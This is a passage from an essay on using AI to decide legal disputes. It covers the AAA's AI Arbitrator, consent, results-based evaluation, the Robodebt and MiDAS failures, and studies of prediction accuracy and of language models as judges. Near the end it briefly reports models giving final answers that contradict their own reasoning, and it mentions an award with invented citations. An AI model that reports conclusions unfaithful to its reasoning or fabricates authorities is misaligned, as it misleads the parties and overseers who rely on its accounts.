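| Opt-in | Both sides agree to use the service | Everything |
| Submissions | The parties upload arguments, evidence and legal authorities, and the AI summarises them | The summaries, which they can correct |
| Case summary | The AI sets out the positions, the key issues and a timeline | The summary, on which they can comment |
| Analysis | The AI analyses the key issues, and the arbitrator gives feedback | Nothing |
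| Draft award | The AI proposes an award, and the arbitrator revises it as needed | Nothing |
| Final award | The arbitrator finalises and issues the award | The award |

On paper, using the AI arbitrator is voluntary. The American Arbitration Association promises an ordinary arbitration if either side prefers one, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* describes a narrow product that parties "must affirmatively choose".

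The restriction to documents matters as much as the opt-in, because it means the software doesn't have to judge whether a witness is honest, a task Valvoda and colleagues consider especially hard for software. Dechert reports that the association itself considers the tool "not suitable" at present for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts.

Before the launch, the American Arbitration Association promised in *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* to add industries, dispute types and higher-value claims in 2026. By late 2026 it had added commercial cases, but still only those with two parties and no witnesses. In August 2026 Vos could not tell whether the limit on a claim's value was $25,000 or $50,000. The contractor's $40,000 claim would qualify only under the higher limit.

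Everything known about the tool's performance comes from the American Arbitration Association. The more than 1,500 awards it says the tool was trained on were all construction awards, so a company with a commercial dispute can learn little from them about how well the software will handle its case. The association also claims cost savings of 35–45% and resolution 20–25% faster. Neither figure measures whether the awards were right. The association advertises these savings for both commercial and construction cases, but it attributes its early results only to construction disputes and does not state how many cases they cover.

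The human signature is supposed to make the award a human decision. In Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, the association's Mr Barton confirms that the arbitrator "remains responsible for the decision and the signed award". But the parties never see the draft, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote it or signed it after ten minutes. The parties to the annulled Quebec award also had a human arbitrator. To consent knowingly, the contractor would need to know how often arbitrators change the drafts and how long they spend on each one, because a low rate of changes could mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them closely.

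### Whether the consent is free

By the association's figures, an arbitration that normally costs $10,000 would cost $5,500 to $6,500 with the AI Arbitrator, and one that normally takes 100 days would take 75 to 80. A contractor with $40,000 at stake can probably afford to refuse those savings. Vos's injured claimant has a harder choice between an answer in minutes at little or no cost and a hearing in two years. Nobody is forcing her to choose the quick answer, and people often settle for less to avoid a wait. But if she needs the money for rent, her agreement is poor evidence that she trusts the software.

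The problem gets worse if the same body pays for both human and machine decisions. A government that saves money on every machine decision has a reason to leave judicial posts unfilled, and the longer wait for a judge would push more claimants to accept the machine. Vos predicts that acceptance "will rapidly become automatic" as people see how much quicker and cheaper the machine is. It is hard to see how automatic consent can also be informed. Claimants' agreement would mean more if they could still get a human hearing for the same fee and within, say, six months.

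Requiring both sides to agree can also favour the wrong party. A customer who owes a contractor $40,000 benefits from every month of delay, and she can refuse to let software decide the case more quickly. The requirement protects the contractor from having software decide his case without his consent, but it also lets the customer block a software decision that he wants.

One party may also have more information than the other. The American Arbitration Association (2026) designed its Resolution Simulator, which runs on the AI Arbitrator, for use by one party. Suppose the contractor runs his case through the simulator, sees that he would win, and then proposes the AI Arbitrator to a customer who has never heard of the simulator. If she accepts, both have agreed to the same process, but only he has a good idea of how the draft will come out. If she runs a simulation first and sees that she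 would lose, she will probably refuse.

Consent is most doubtful in standard-form contracts. Vos thinks that clauses sending disputes to an AI arbitrator could become widespread, and he cites eBay as evidence that people accept such decisions. He reports that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention. But most eBay users probably agreed to its terms without reading them when they signed up, and few have much at stake in a single purchase.

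A building subcontractor might have to accept the main contractor's printed terms or lose the job. If those terms include an AI arbitration clause, he formally agrees to it long before he knows what the dispute will be about. Vos's support for "competent commercial parties" fits two firms whose lawyers negotiated the clause much better than it fits a homeowner or a small subcontractor. The arbitration provider could ask both sides to agree again once a dispute has arisen. By then, the subcontractor would know how much money was at stake and whether the case depended on his word against the main contractor's, which documents alone might not settle.

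## The case for judging tools by their results

A person who applies for a benefit or bail cannot choose who decides her case, so asking whether she consented gives little guidance on whether software may decide it. On the results-based view, a tool may decide alone if it does at least as well as the process it would replace. It has to give reasons or show mercy only where doing so would improve its decisions.

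### The existing process as the baseline

*Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in a book edited by Ryberg and Roberts, reports Chiao's argument that sentencing software should be compared with the way courts sentence now, not with an ideal that no court has reached. Suppose a benefits office gets 120 of every 1,000 claims wrong, and a tool would get 80 wrong. Rejecting the tool because of its 80 mistakes means keeping a process that makes 120.

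A tool that makes fewer mistakes overall can still leave some people worse off. The tool might correct 70 of the office's 120 mistakes and make 30 new ones. A claimant among those 30 could fairly object that the office would have decided her case correctly. Defenders of the results-based view reply that if the office kept its present process, 70 other people could object that the tool would have decided their cases correctly, and that neither group has a better claim to be spared a mistake.

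The same reasoning applies to bias. A risk score fitted to arrest records inherits any bias in whom the police arrest, but so does a judge who reads the same records. It is therefore useful to compare how much bias each one adds.

Counting mistakes requires some agreement on what a mistake is. Surden (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, observes that AI works best on tasks with clear rules and definite right answers, such as sorting spam, and badly where people must choose between competing values, such as when deciding which neighbourhood gets a homeless shelter. Some of his claims about the limits of software are outdated now that language models exist, including his doubt that it could produce a persuasive essay, but his distinction still shows where results are easiest to compare. An auditor can check a pension calculation against the statute but has no similar way to check the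 decision about where to put the shelter.

### Volokh's blind test

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, applies the results-based view to judges. He would enter a program in a competition against, say, ten average human judges, with ten tasks for each contestant. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, would assess the work without knowing which contestant was the program. If the program did at least as well as the average contestant, it would be good enough to replace a human judge. The human contestants should come from the pool the program would replace, so a program meant for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges.

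Experts disagree about the answers to questions of law, so each panel member would judge an opinion by whether it persuaded her that its result was legally correct, rather than by an answer key. Volokh uses the same standard to design the judge. The program writes the most persuasive opinion it can for every possible result, estimates how persuasive each one is, and chooses the result whose opinion scores highest. In the contractor's case, it would rule for him if the opinion in his favor scored 0.7 and the one in the customer's favor scored 0.6.

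Questions of fact need a different test, because an eloquent account of who ordered the extra work may still be false. Volokh would give the contestants recorded testimony and documents from cases where the organisers know the truth, for example because conclusive evidence emerged later. He concedes that such cases are not typical, since in many disputes nobody ever learns the truth for certain.

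Volokh would have a program begin by drafting opinions for human judges. If they almost never had to revise its drafts, and it also passed the blind test, he would promote it to judge, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner. The firm stops checking each brief because it has judged the associate's work as a whole. He thinks this would require constitutional amendments for American courts, so he expects arbitration to come first. A consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test disputes and acceptable results before either trusted an AI arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association's published figures for its AI Arbitrator would not satisfy them, because those figures cover cost and speed rather than results.

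Volokh does want software to give reasons. Human judges often decide a motion in one line, and people accept this because they trust the judge's character and oath. Software has neither, so he expects it to write more opinions than judges do. He thinks an opinion only has to justify the result. It need not faithfully explain how the program reached it, and he points out that human judges' opinions may not do so either.

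Volokh also answers an objection from Kerr and Mathen, who hold that following a rule requires a shared social life and a commitment to the rule, and that programs have neither. He imagines one program that applies programmed legal rules and another that generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent. If expert readers find that the second program's opinions fit the law better, he sees no reason to prefer the first merely because it "follows" rules. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) quotes him asking why anyone would prefer judges "proven to produce a worse work product".

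The persuasion standard is the weakest part of this proposal. Vos mentioned experiments in which machines wrote equally compelling reasons for opposite results. A program that can do this might pass Volokh's test whichever way it rules. That may not matter much in a close case, where human judges would split as well, but in a clear case a skilled writer can make the wrong side look right to someone who reads only the opinion. The Quebec award with invented citations might have persuaded a panel that did not look them up. The panel would therefore need the whole file, both sides' arguments and time to check the authorities.

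Ten tasks are also too few. A program that fails badly in one case in 20 has about a 60% chance of completing ten without a bad failure (0.95 to the tenth power). The organisers would need about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of cases. In a court with a million cases a year, a fault that common would affect 10,000 of them.

### Whether there is a right to a human decision

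The people in those 10,000 cases might claim a right to a human decision, however good the average result was. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) finds that none of four possible grounds supports a general right of this kind against the state: accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and wider effects on society.

Huq argues that American law promises people a process with an acceptable rate of error rather than a correct result in every case. Even proof beyond a reasonable doubt allows for some mistaken convictions. If a tool makes fewer mistakes than officials across all cases, accuracy is a reason to prefer the tool. Huq thinks tools often do make fewer mistakes on tasks that either could do, and cites studies of bail.

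He also doubts that people have a right to take part for its own sake. Most criminal defendants use the right to a lawyer, which looks like a right to take part, to choose someone who will speak for them. This reply is less convincing than the one on accuracy, because a defendant who speaks through a lawyer still has her side put to a person who can respond to it, which is much more than filling in a form.

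Huq worries more about some of the wider effects. Software makes each additional use of a power cheaper for a government, while requiring human decisions slows the government down. He doubts that an individual right is the way to deal with this, because the people most exposed to the state are badly placed to enforce one against it.

Huq would not let a tool decide if there are too few past data, if nothing measurable corresponds to what the decision is about, or if the decision requires a moral judgment. He would therefore keep many civil and criminal trials away from machines, but let machines decide welfare claims and make predictions for bail and sentencing. Within those limits he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The tool must not rely on flawed data, it must meet the common standards of its industry, and it must respect due process, privacy and equality. He admits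 that the last requirement needs more work. His use of "calibrated" is broader than that of statisticians, who call a forecast calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his aim as "better machines rather than their substitution with humans".

Two of Huq's examples show the harm each kind of mistake can do. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective program that predicted which water pipes were defective. The people who then chose which pipes to check found defective ones at a far lower rate. In the other example, which Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious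 person looked into the result.

A right to a well-calibrated tool might have made experiences like Taylor's rarer, but once the check had flagged her, she needed someone who could correct the mistake. But individual appeals don't always reduce mistakes. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives a hypothetical example in which a grading tool's low marks are correct, but wealthy parents persuade reviewers to raise them. It concludes that reviewers must also examine how the tool performs overall.

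Solove and Matsumi (2024) reject the argument that human flaws justify letting machines decide. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not yet ready to handle and may never be. They also warn that relying on whatever can be counted changes the decision itself. For example, an official might be legally required to decide whether a claimant had a good reason for missing appointments, while a tool only counts the missed appointments. The tool could make fewer errors in counting than the official makes in judging reasons, but that would not show that it makes the legal decision better. Huq's limits exclude some of these cases, but an office that checked only the accuracy of the count could easily overlook the change.

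### People who would otherwise get no decision

The results-based view is most attractive when the existing process barely serves the people it is meant for. A tenant whose landlord wrongly keeps a $900 deposit is unlikely to pay a lawyer $2,000 to recover it. She can argue the case herself against the landlord's agent, who is in court every week, or give up. Her alternative to a machine's decision is a poor hearing or none, so it makes little sense to compare the machine with a well-argued trial. Volokh expects that a program that matched average judges would be cheaper and quicker, and so would make courts more accessible to poor and middle-class litigants.

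A tool could do more good than a court even if it were less accurate, as an invented example shows. Of 200 tenants in dispute with their landlords over deposits, 100 are owed the money and 100 are not. Only 20 in each group would go to court, which decides nine cases in ten correctly. If a free online tool were available, 70 in each group would use it, but it decides only eight in ten correctly.

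| | Court | Online tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants owed the deposit who get it | 18 of 100 | 56 of 100 |
| Tenants not owed it who get it anyway | 2 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Disputes that end correctly | 116 of 200 | 142 of 200 |

Among decided cases, the court is more accurate than the tool, at 90% to 80%, but this comparison leaves out the tenants who never sued. Once they are included, the tool does better, although the number of landlords who lose money they should have kept rises from 2 to 14. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on how serious an unjust order to pay is compared with an unreturned deposit, which an error rate does not measure.

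Comparing software only with the existing process also carries a risk. A government could underfund its courts until almost any software looked better. Poor tenants would then have their cases decided by software, while companies would still get judges. Langford's *Taming the Digital Leviathan* reports both hopes that AI will democratise legal services and warnings of arbitrariness and new inequality. A fair baseline would also include the process that the state could reasonably provide, such as a simple hearing with free advice.

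### Better by what standard

Even a comparison with a fair baseline needs a standard for what counts as better. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* agrees with Chiao that a change can be worthwhile without being perfect, but argues that nobody can call it an improvement without knowing the ideal it is meant to approach. The paper proposes comparing human and AI judges by how far each can make legitimate sentencing decisions. A decision is legitimate in the normative sense if it deserves acceptance, and in the empirical sense if people do accept it. A tool might sentence more consistently than judges and still fall short in both senses, for instance if its supplier kept the scoring secret and nobody was accountable for it.

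Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new republic in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. The model interprets legal texts far better than the median federal judge, and citizens can use it to learn beforehand exactly how it would rule on what they plan to do. The country needs no case law, judges or lawyers. Kieffaber says that textualists, who think judges should simply apply the words of a law, must accept this system, but predicts that they won't. Anyone who still rejects it after reflection must value something in judging besides correct and predictable results.

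Chesterman suggests in *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?* that a rational answer is enough for many questions. For others, how and why someone reached the answer, and who is accountable for it, may matter more than the answer itself. Afrouzi goes further and argues that even an accurate prediction of a good judge's ruling would be undesirable as a judgment, because it comes from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts.

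A defender of results could answer that a fair hearing and an accountable decision-maker are themselves results. Surden's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2019) lists legal values that AI "may diminish or enhance", including equal treatment, independent review, procedural fairness and access to justice. An assessment that considered all of these would no longer produce a single error count, and somebody would have to decide how much independent review to give up for easier access. Accuracy alone is already hard to establish. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* finds it difficult to show that a machine is more accurate than a human judge in any particular area of law, even in bail, where advocates of robot judges have numbers to compare.

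How much the objection matters depends on the decision. A burglar may reasonably want a person to consider what he says before sending him to prison, while a pensioner waiting for her monthly payment probably just wants the right amount. The objection is weakest for routine calculations made in large numbers, where the case for automation seems strongest. But two governments have already automated decisions of that kind, with very bad results.

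### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 until late 2019, looked for people the welfare agency had overpaid. A benefit depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's earnings records covered longer periods, often a whole year. The software spread the recorded earnings evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims a benefit only while she is out of work. Her annual income is A$26,000, so averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. Under a benefit rule invented for this example, she is entitled to A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100.

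| Each fortnight on benefit | Using actual earnings | Using averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the software produces a debt of A$5,850 for a woman who reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The same method gives the right answer for someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight. Its errors therefore fell on people with irregular work, who are likely to need a benefit for part of the year.

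The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Officials used to investigate mismatches themselves and could ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, the agency told the recipient to explain the difference, which could mean finding years-old payslips. If she did not answer or could not find them, the software could use the average. By law, the government had to show that she owed the money, but an average could not show what she had earned in any given fortnight.

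In 2021 Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in the class action Prygodicz v Commonwealth. It put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government had collected about A$750 million of that total.

Appeals did little to stop this. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging alone did not prove a debt. The government kept sending demands and did not challenge those rulings in a higher court, where a judge could have settled the question for everyone. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato had brought.

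In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had warned before the launch that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal that went to ministers did not disclose their warning. The commission also heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The program compared claimants' reports with employers' reports, and for nearly two years it could issue a fraud finding against a claimant without any employee reviewing the case.

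Claimants sued, and in Cahoo v. SAS Analytics (2019) a federal appeals court allowed part of their case to continue. They alleged that MiDAS, like Robodebt, spread earnings evenly, in this case over three months. When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer opened because their claims had ended. It treated a failure to reply within ten days as grounds for finding fraud. The agency could then demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the benefit, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

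The agency later reviewed its findings and published the results in 2017. MiDAS had decided about 40,200 fraud cases on its own, and 85% of those findings were wrong. Staff had taken some part in about 22,600 other cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. Together, these rates imply roughly 44,000 false findings of fraud.

The error rate was lower by almost half when staff were involved. Staff may have caused the difference, but the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, and the cases that reached staff may have been different from the start. The 44% is the more useful figure for anyone who relies on a human in the loop, because the agency wrongly accused almost 10,000 claimants in decisions that people took part in.

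### Whether an honest test would have stopped them

Neither system is good evidence about learned prediction, because both relied heavily on rules that programmers had written. Robodebt's central rule was an easily checked division. Requiring explanations would not have been enough to stop it. The explanation "We divided your annual income by 26" would have been accurate even when the debt was false, and many recipients who understood it still had no payslips to prove the debt wrong.

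An official who wrongly suspects one claimant spends an afternoon on the file and may notice the mistake. A program can repeat the mistake in thousands of letters at almost no extra cost. Huq saw this danger in making state power cheaper to use. The low cost that would let a tenant bring a claim over $900 also lets a government make claims against people who cannot afford to defend themselves. When silence counts against the recipient, the people least able to respond are the most likely to lose.

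Defenders of the results-based view reply that both systems would have failed a proper test. Before the launch, Australian officials could have taken 500 finished files that contained every payslip, run the averaging rule on them and compared the resulting debts with those calculated from the payslips. Any file from someone who had worked for half the year would have exposed the fault. These defenders argue that the governments' mistake was using the systems without measuring the results that mattered to the people who received the demands, rather than trusting results too much.

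The reply is partly right, but the test must do more than count successful complaints. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 demands, 300 of them are false, and only 60 of the people wrongly accused contest theirs and win. The agency's records would show an error rate of 6% when the true rate is 30%. To account for the other 240 errors, someone would have to check a random sample of the demands against the evidence, whether or not the recipients had complained. Sampling would not fix an unlawful method, though, because a tool could be accurate and still break the law. Robodebt's method was inaccurate and unlawful for the same reason, since it used average earnings where the law required actual fortnightly earnings.

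An agency also has to choose which results to count. The Australian government promoted Robodebt as a way to save money, and by that measure false debts helped as long as people paid them. In the example above, the woman's A$5,850 would have counted as a saving.

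## How accurate the predictions are

An auditor can check a Robodebt demand against the payslips, and a forecast of a court's decision should be just as easy to check once the court decides the case. But most published tests give the software material that nobody had before the decision, so their accuracy figures overstate what a tool could do for a contractor whose case is still open.

### Facts written after the verdict

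Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found that only 12 (7%) did so, as *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) reports. Many of the others gave the model the text of the judgment, including the verdict. Computer scientists call it leakage when a model is tested with information it won't have in real use. The few models that did predict decisions were much less accurate.

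Even with the verdict deleted, a judge's account of the facts can reveal how she ruled. She writes it after hearing the evidence, usually knowing how she will rule, and dwells on the facts that support her ruling. If she is about to dismiss a contractor's claim for extra work, she may write that he produced no signed order, but if she believed him, she might begin with the customer's daily visits to the site. A model can learn to spot such differences without learning any contract law. No such account exists before the hearing, when there are only two sets of letters that contradict each other.

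*The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024) is a collection of UK employment tribunal decisions for testing forecasters. It leaves out explicit statements of the outcome, but the remaining facts and claims are the judges' own summaries of what the parties said. The legal experts who made predictions for comparison worked from the same summaries. The comparison is therefore fair, but it doesn't measure how well the software or the experts would do with the parties' original documents.

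The labels used to score predictions can be uncertain too. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), which also uses tribunal judgments, instructs annotators to record a loss as a failure on the merits if the judgment does not state the basis for the loss. Some of those claims may have failed because of a missed deadline instead.

The best-known figures are for the European Court of Human Rights. In work published in 2020, Medvedeva and colleagues predicted whether the court would find a violation and were right in 75% of cases on average. Using only the judges' surnames, they were right in 65%, so the text of the cases added only about ten percentage points. The 75% test mixed older and newer cases, so the model could learn from later decisions before predicting earlier ones. When the researchers trained it on earlier cases and tested it on later ones, as a lawyer would have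 to use it, accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%. Even in that test, the model used facts that the court itself had written up.

### One accuracy figure for two kinds of answer

Suppose the court finds a violation in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a forecaster is right 75% of the time whether or not the court finds one.

| | Tool predicts a violation | Tool predicts no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Court finds a violation (900) | 675 | 225 |
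| Court finds no violation (100) | 25 | 75 |
| Share of these predictions that are right | 96% | 25% |

The tool predicts "no violation" 300 times and is right only 75 times. If the court's registry used that prediction to turn applicants away, it would reject three good cases for every bad one. The tool's predictions of a violation look better than they are, because 90% of the cases end in a violation anyway.

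A test can easily hide this. Researchers often balance their data so that half the cases end each way, which keeps a model from scoring well by always giving the more common answer. In a test with 500 cases of each kind, 75% of the same tool's predictions of either type would be right. The 25% figure appears only when the tool is used on the court's real caseload. A developer should therefore report how often each type of prediction is right at the base rate of the office that will use the tool.

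### Forecasts from the court file

Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, avoided most of these problems. They collected 102,721 American civil cases from state and federal courts and had their model predict anew at each filing whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The model never saw the document that recorded the outcome, or anything else filed on or after that document's date. It could compare a case only with cases that courts had resolved before that case began. The researchers trained the model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

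The model was right for 61% of the documents in the test. Always predicting a settlement would have been right for 45%. Because the test scores each document separately, a case with 40 filings counts 40 times as much as a case with one, so 61% is not quite the share of lawsuits the model can forecast.

The average combines forecasts that differ widely in reliability. When the model predicted a win for the plaintiff, it was right 77% of the time, but it identified only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs went on to win. It identified 84% of the documents from cases that settled, mostly because it predicted settlement so often, and 43% of its settlement predictions were wrong. A predicted win is therefore informative for a contractor who is suing, but he may well win even if the model predicts another outcome.

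The model's confidence is more useful. When it gave an outcome a probability above 90%, it was right for 97% of the documents where it predicted a plaintiff's win and 95% of those where it predicted a loss. Only about one document in 20 got such a confident forecast. An office that acted only on these forecasts would act on about 50 of 1,000 filings, get roughly two wrong, and leave the other 950 to a person.

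Even those 50 need to be interpreted with care. Lera and colleagues note that state courts mostly handle routine, low-value claims, often brought by large companies against people without lawyers. Some outcomes may be predictable just because of who the parties are. If a debt collector sues 100 people and 90 never reply, a forecast that the collector will win is nearly always right. But the forecast doesn't show how many of the 90 owed the money, and a tool that turned it into a judgment would let the collector win without proving that they did.

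Adding more information improved the predictions surprisingly little. A simple model that used basic facts, such as the area of law and the type of party, was right 58% of the time. Adding the text of the filings, similar past cases, and the records of judges and law firms raised this to 61%. The gain came in cases that were already fairly clear, and the richer model did no better in the most uncertain ones. When the researchers compared cases of similar length, forecasts did not become more certain as a case went on. The researchers cannot tell whether the uncertainty remains because the law does not settle these cases or because the parties know things that are not in the file. Either way, a developer can't count on more data to fix the forecasts.

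### Risk scores and the defendants nobody released

New York's 2012 evaluation of COMPAS reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.71. This means there was about a 71% chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would give 1. The civil forecasts of Lera and colleagues have AUCs from 0.74 to 0.81.

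AUC measures only how well a tool's scores rank people, so an AUC of 0.71 does not mean that 71% of predictions are right. If a developer added ten points to everyone's score, the AUC would stay the same, although many more people would be above a fixed cut-off. AUC also doesn't depend on how common reoffending is, so a judge can't use it to work out how many of the people the tool flags will reoffend.

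Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that found COMPAS was about 65% accurate overall and produced twice as many false positives for Black defendants as for White defendants. Most of the people COMPAS rated as high risk for violent crime did not later commit a violent crime.

Dressel and Farid (2018) then tested whether ordinary people could match that 65% accuracy. They recruited people online, with no background in criminal justice, and gave them a short description of each defendant. COMPAS was no more accurate than they were. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions also matched it. The comparison slightly favors the participants, who learned after each answer whether they had been right, while a judge may never find out. But the results still weaken the case for a commercial product with a long questionnaire, because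 a court could calculate the simpler formula by hand.

A score can also fail when it is used in a place that differs from those in its training data. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, another American risk score, trained it on 1.5 million cases from across the country. In Cook County, Illinois, the rate of violent reoffending was a tenth of the rate in those data, according to Kapoor and colleagues. As in the earlier bail example, a lower base rate makes a larger share of a tool's flags wrong even if its error rates stay the same.

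The strongest evidence for risk scores comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018), which simulated bail decisions in New York City. Because outcomes were missing for jailed defendants, the paper relied partly on differences between judges.

Suppose a lenient judge jails 10 of every 100 defendants and a strict one jails 30, and the court assigns cases more or less at random, so both see similar people. A researcher takes the 90 people the lenient judge released and uses the software to pick the 20 riskiest, as if to jail them too. The other 70 were also released, so the records show how many of them missed court. If fewer of them missed court than of the 70 the strict judge released, the software chose better than the strict judge.

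The software chose better than the judges. In the full simulation, it cut missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people, or jailed about 40% fewer people without increasing missed dates. But these estimates include people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to guess how they would have behaved from released defendants with similar records. A judge may have jailed a man because he said in court that he was leaving the state. If the data omit that, the simulation will underestimate his risk. The comparison between judges largely avoids this guesswork, but it can only test jailing more people than the lenient judge did, not releasing people whom every judge had jailed.

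### Language models forecasting the Supreme Court

Tests of language models can suffer from another form of leakage, which Kapoor and colleagues call contamination. The test questions, or something close to them, may have been in the training data, so a model that seems to predict a famous old judgment may be reproducing it from that data. In their example from programming, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, solved ten out of ten easy competition problems from before its training data ended and none of ten recent ones.

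Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, used new cases instead. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to predict every case the United States Supreme Court heard in the term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before the term began, so they could not have learned the decisions in training. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions with surprising accuracy, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated how well the models did.

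Two features of the court make high scores easy. Feldman, who writes about Supreme Court statistics, notes that the party who brings the appeal has historically won at least 66% of the time, so always predicting a win for that party would have been right at least that often. Katz and colleagues' older model got about 70% of outcomes right across two centuries of cases, which is less impressive by comparison, although the two figures cover different periods. Feldman also warns against confusing accuracy on votes with accuracy on winners. In a five-to-four case, a model can get eight of the nine votes right, or 89%, and still predict the wrong winner.

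The term was also easy to predict. Nielson (2026) writes in *An Unsurprising Term from an Unsurprising Court* that the court decided almost every case as most observers had predicted, especially after hearing oral argument. A language model that did well that term may therefore have done no better than an attentive lawyer. A fair comparison would give the model and the lawyer the same documents on the same day.

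### Language models in the judge's chair

A model that forecasts judges badly may still apply the law well. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated on OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. Each judge decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent.

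The judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent. GPT-4o did the reverse, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried different prompts but could not make it behave more like the judges. GPT-4o would have predicted these 31 judges' decisions poorly, although someone who thinks judges should follow precedent would say it decided better than they did.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a problem with a more definite answer. An earlier experiment by Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 federal judges which state's law applies to a car accident. Suppose that two people who live in one state crash in another. A Wyoming court must apply the law of the place where they crashed. A South Dakota court asks which state has the most significant relationship to the dispute, and the researchers took this to mean the state where both people live. They also varied where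 the accident happened and which party seemed more sympathetic, which made eight versions of the case. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the study, gives the results:

| Who decided | Legally correct decisions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

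GPT-4.1 came out only a few months before GPT-5, so results for one model are a poor guide to how the next will perform. The choice of model also matters a great deal to a court that wants to buy one today. Someone could score 50% without reading the rest of the file by always applying the law of the place of the accident, which would get every Wyoming case right and every South Dakota case wrong.

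The judges' 52% has several possible explanations. According to Computertrends, Posner and Saran don't accuse the judges of carelessness, because South Dakota's test leaves room for discretion and a judge may use it to avoid a bad result, so some of the "errors" may have been deliberate. But the French report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* adds that sympathy for a party did not noticeably affect the judges, so it is not an obvious explanation. The judges also made mistakes under Wyoming's fixed rule, which leaves much less room for discretion. The same report describes a flaw in the experiment's design. A judge who prefers the law of the place of the accident will appear to follow the law in Wyoming and depart from it in South Dakota, even if she treats rules and standards alike.

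GPT-5's perfect score is evidence that a 2025 model could apply a known legal test to clear facts more reliably than busy judges. But the score comes from a single legal question with undisputed facts. The original experiments also predate the models, so the models' training data may have included them or discussions of them.

Posner himself does not want such a model as a judge. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out in an April 2026 lecture that the models behave like law students and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" In a close case he would rather "a human flip the coin so we can argue about it". This argument is about who should decide and doesn't make GPT-5's answers less correct.

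*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a harder test, in which several older models took the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears public procurement appeals. GPT-4.1 was more than 97% accurate at extracting facts such as dates and parties, but all the models had severe failings in legal analysis. The human examiners said that the work looked legitimate until one read it carefully, and concluded that it would be "disqualified outright" in a real exam. Another language model marked the same papers and gave very different grades. Developers often use one model to grade another because it is cheap, but in this exam the grades would have misled them. Current models may not fail in the same way. But the exam required drafting a whole decision, which is closer to an arbitrator's work than choosing between two states.

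In real cases, the quality of the argument may also matter. A landlord's lawyer may write a better submission than the tenant, even if the tenant is right. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests how far advocates can sway a machine judge. It gives 20 models or model set-ups identical prompts with arguments from stronger and weaker advocate models. The researchers noticed that the name a model gave as its answer occasionally contradicted the reasoning before it. A test that supplies neutral facts and balanced arguments, as the car accident experiment did, cannot reveal whether better advocacy sways a model or whether its answers contradict its reasoning.

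### Which tasks allow a proper test

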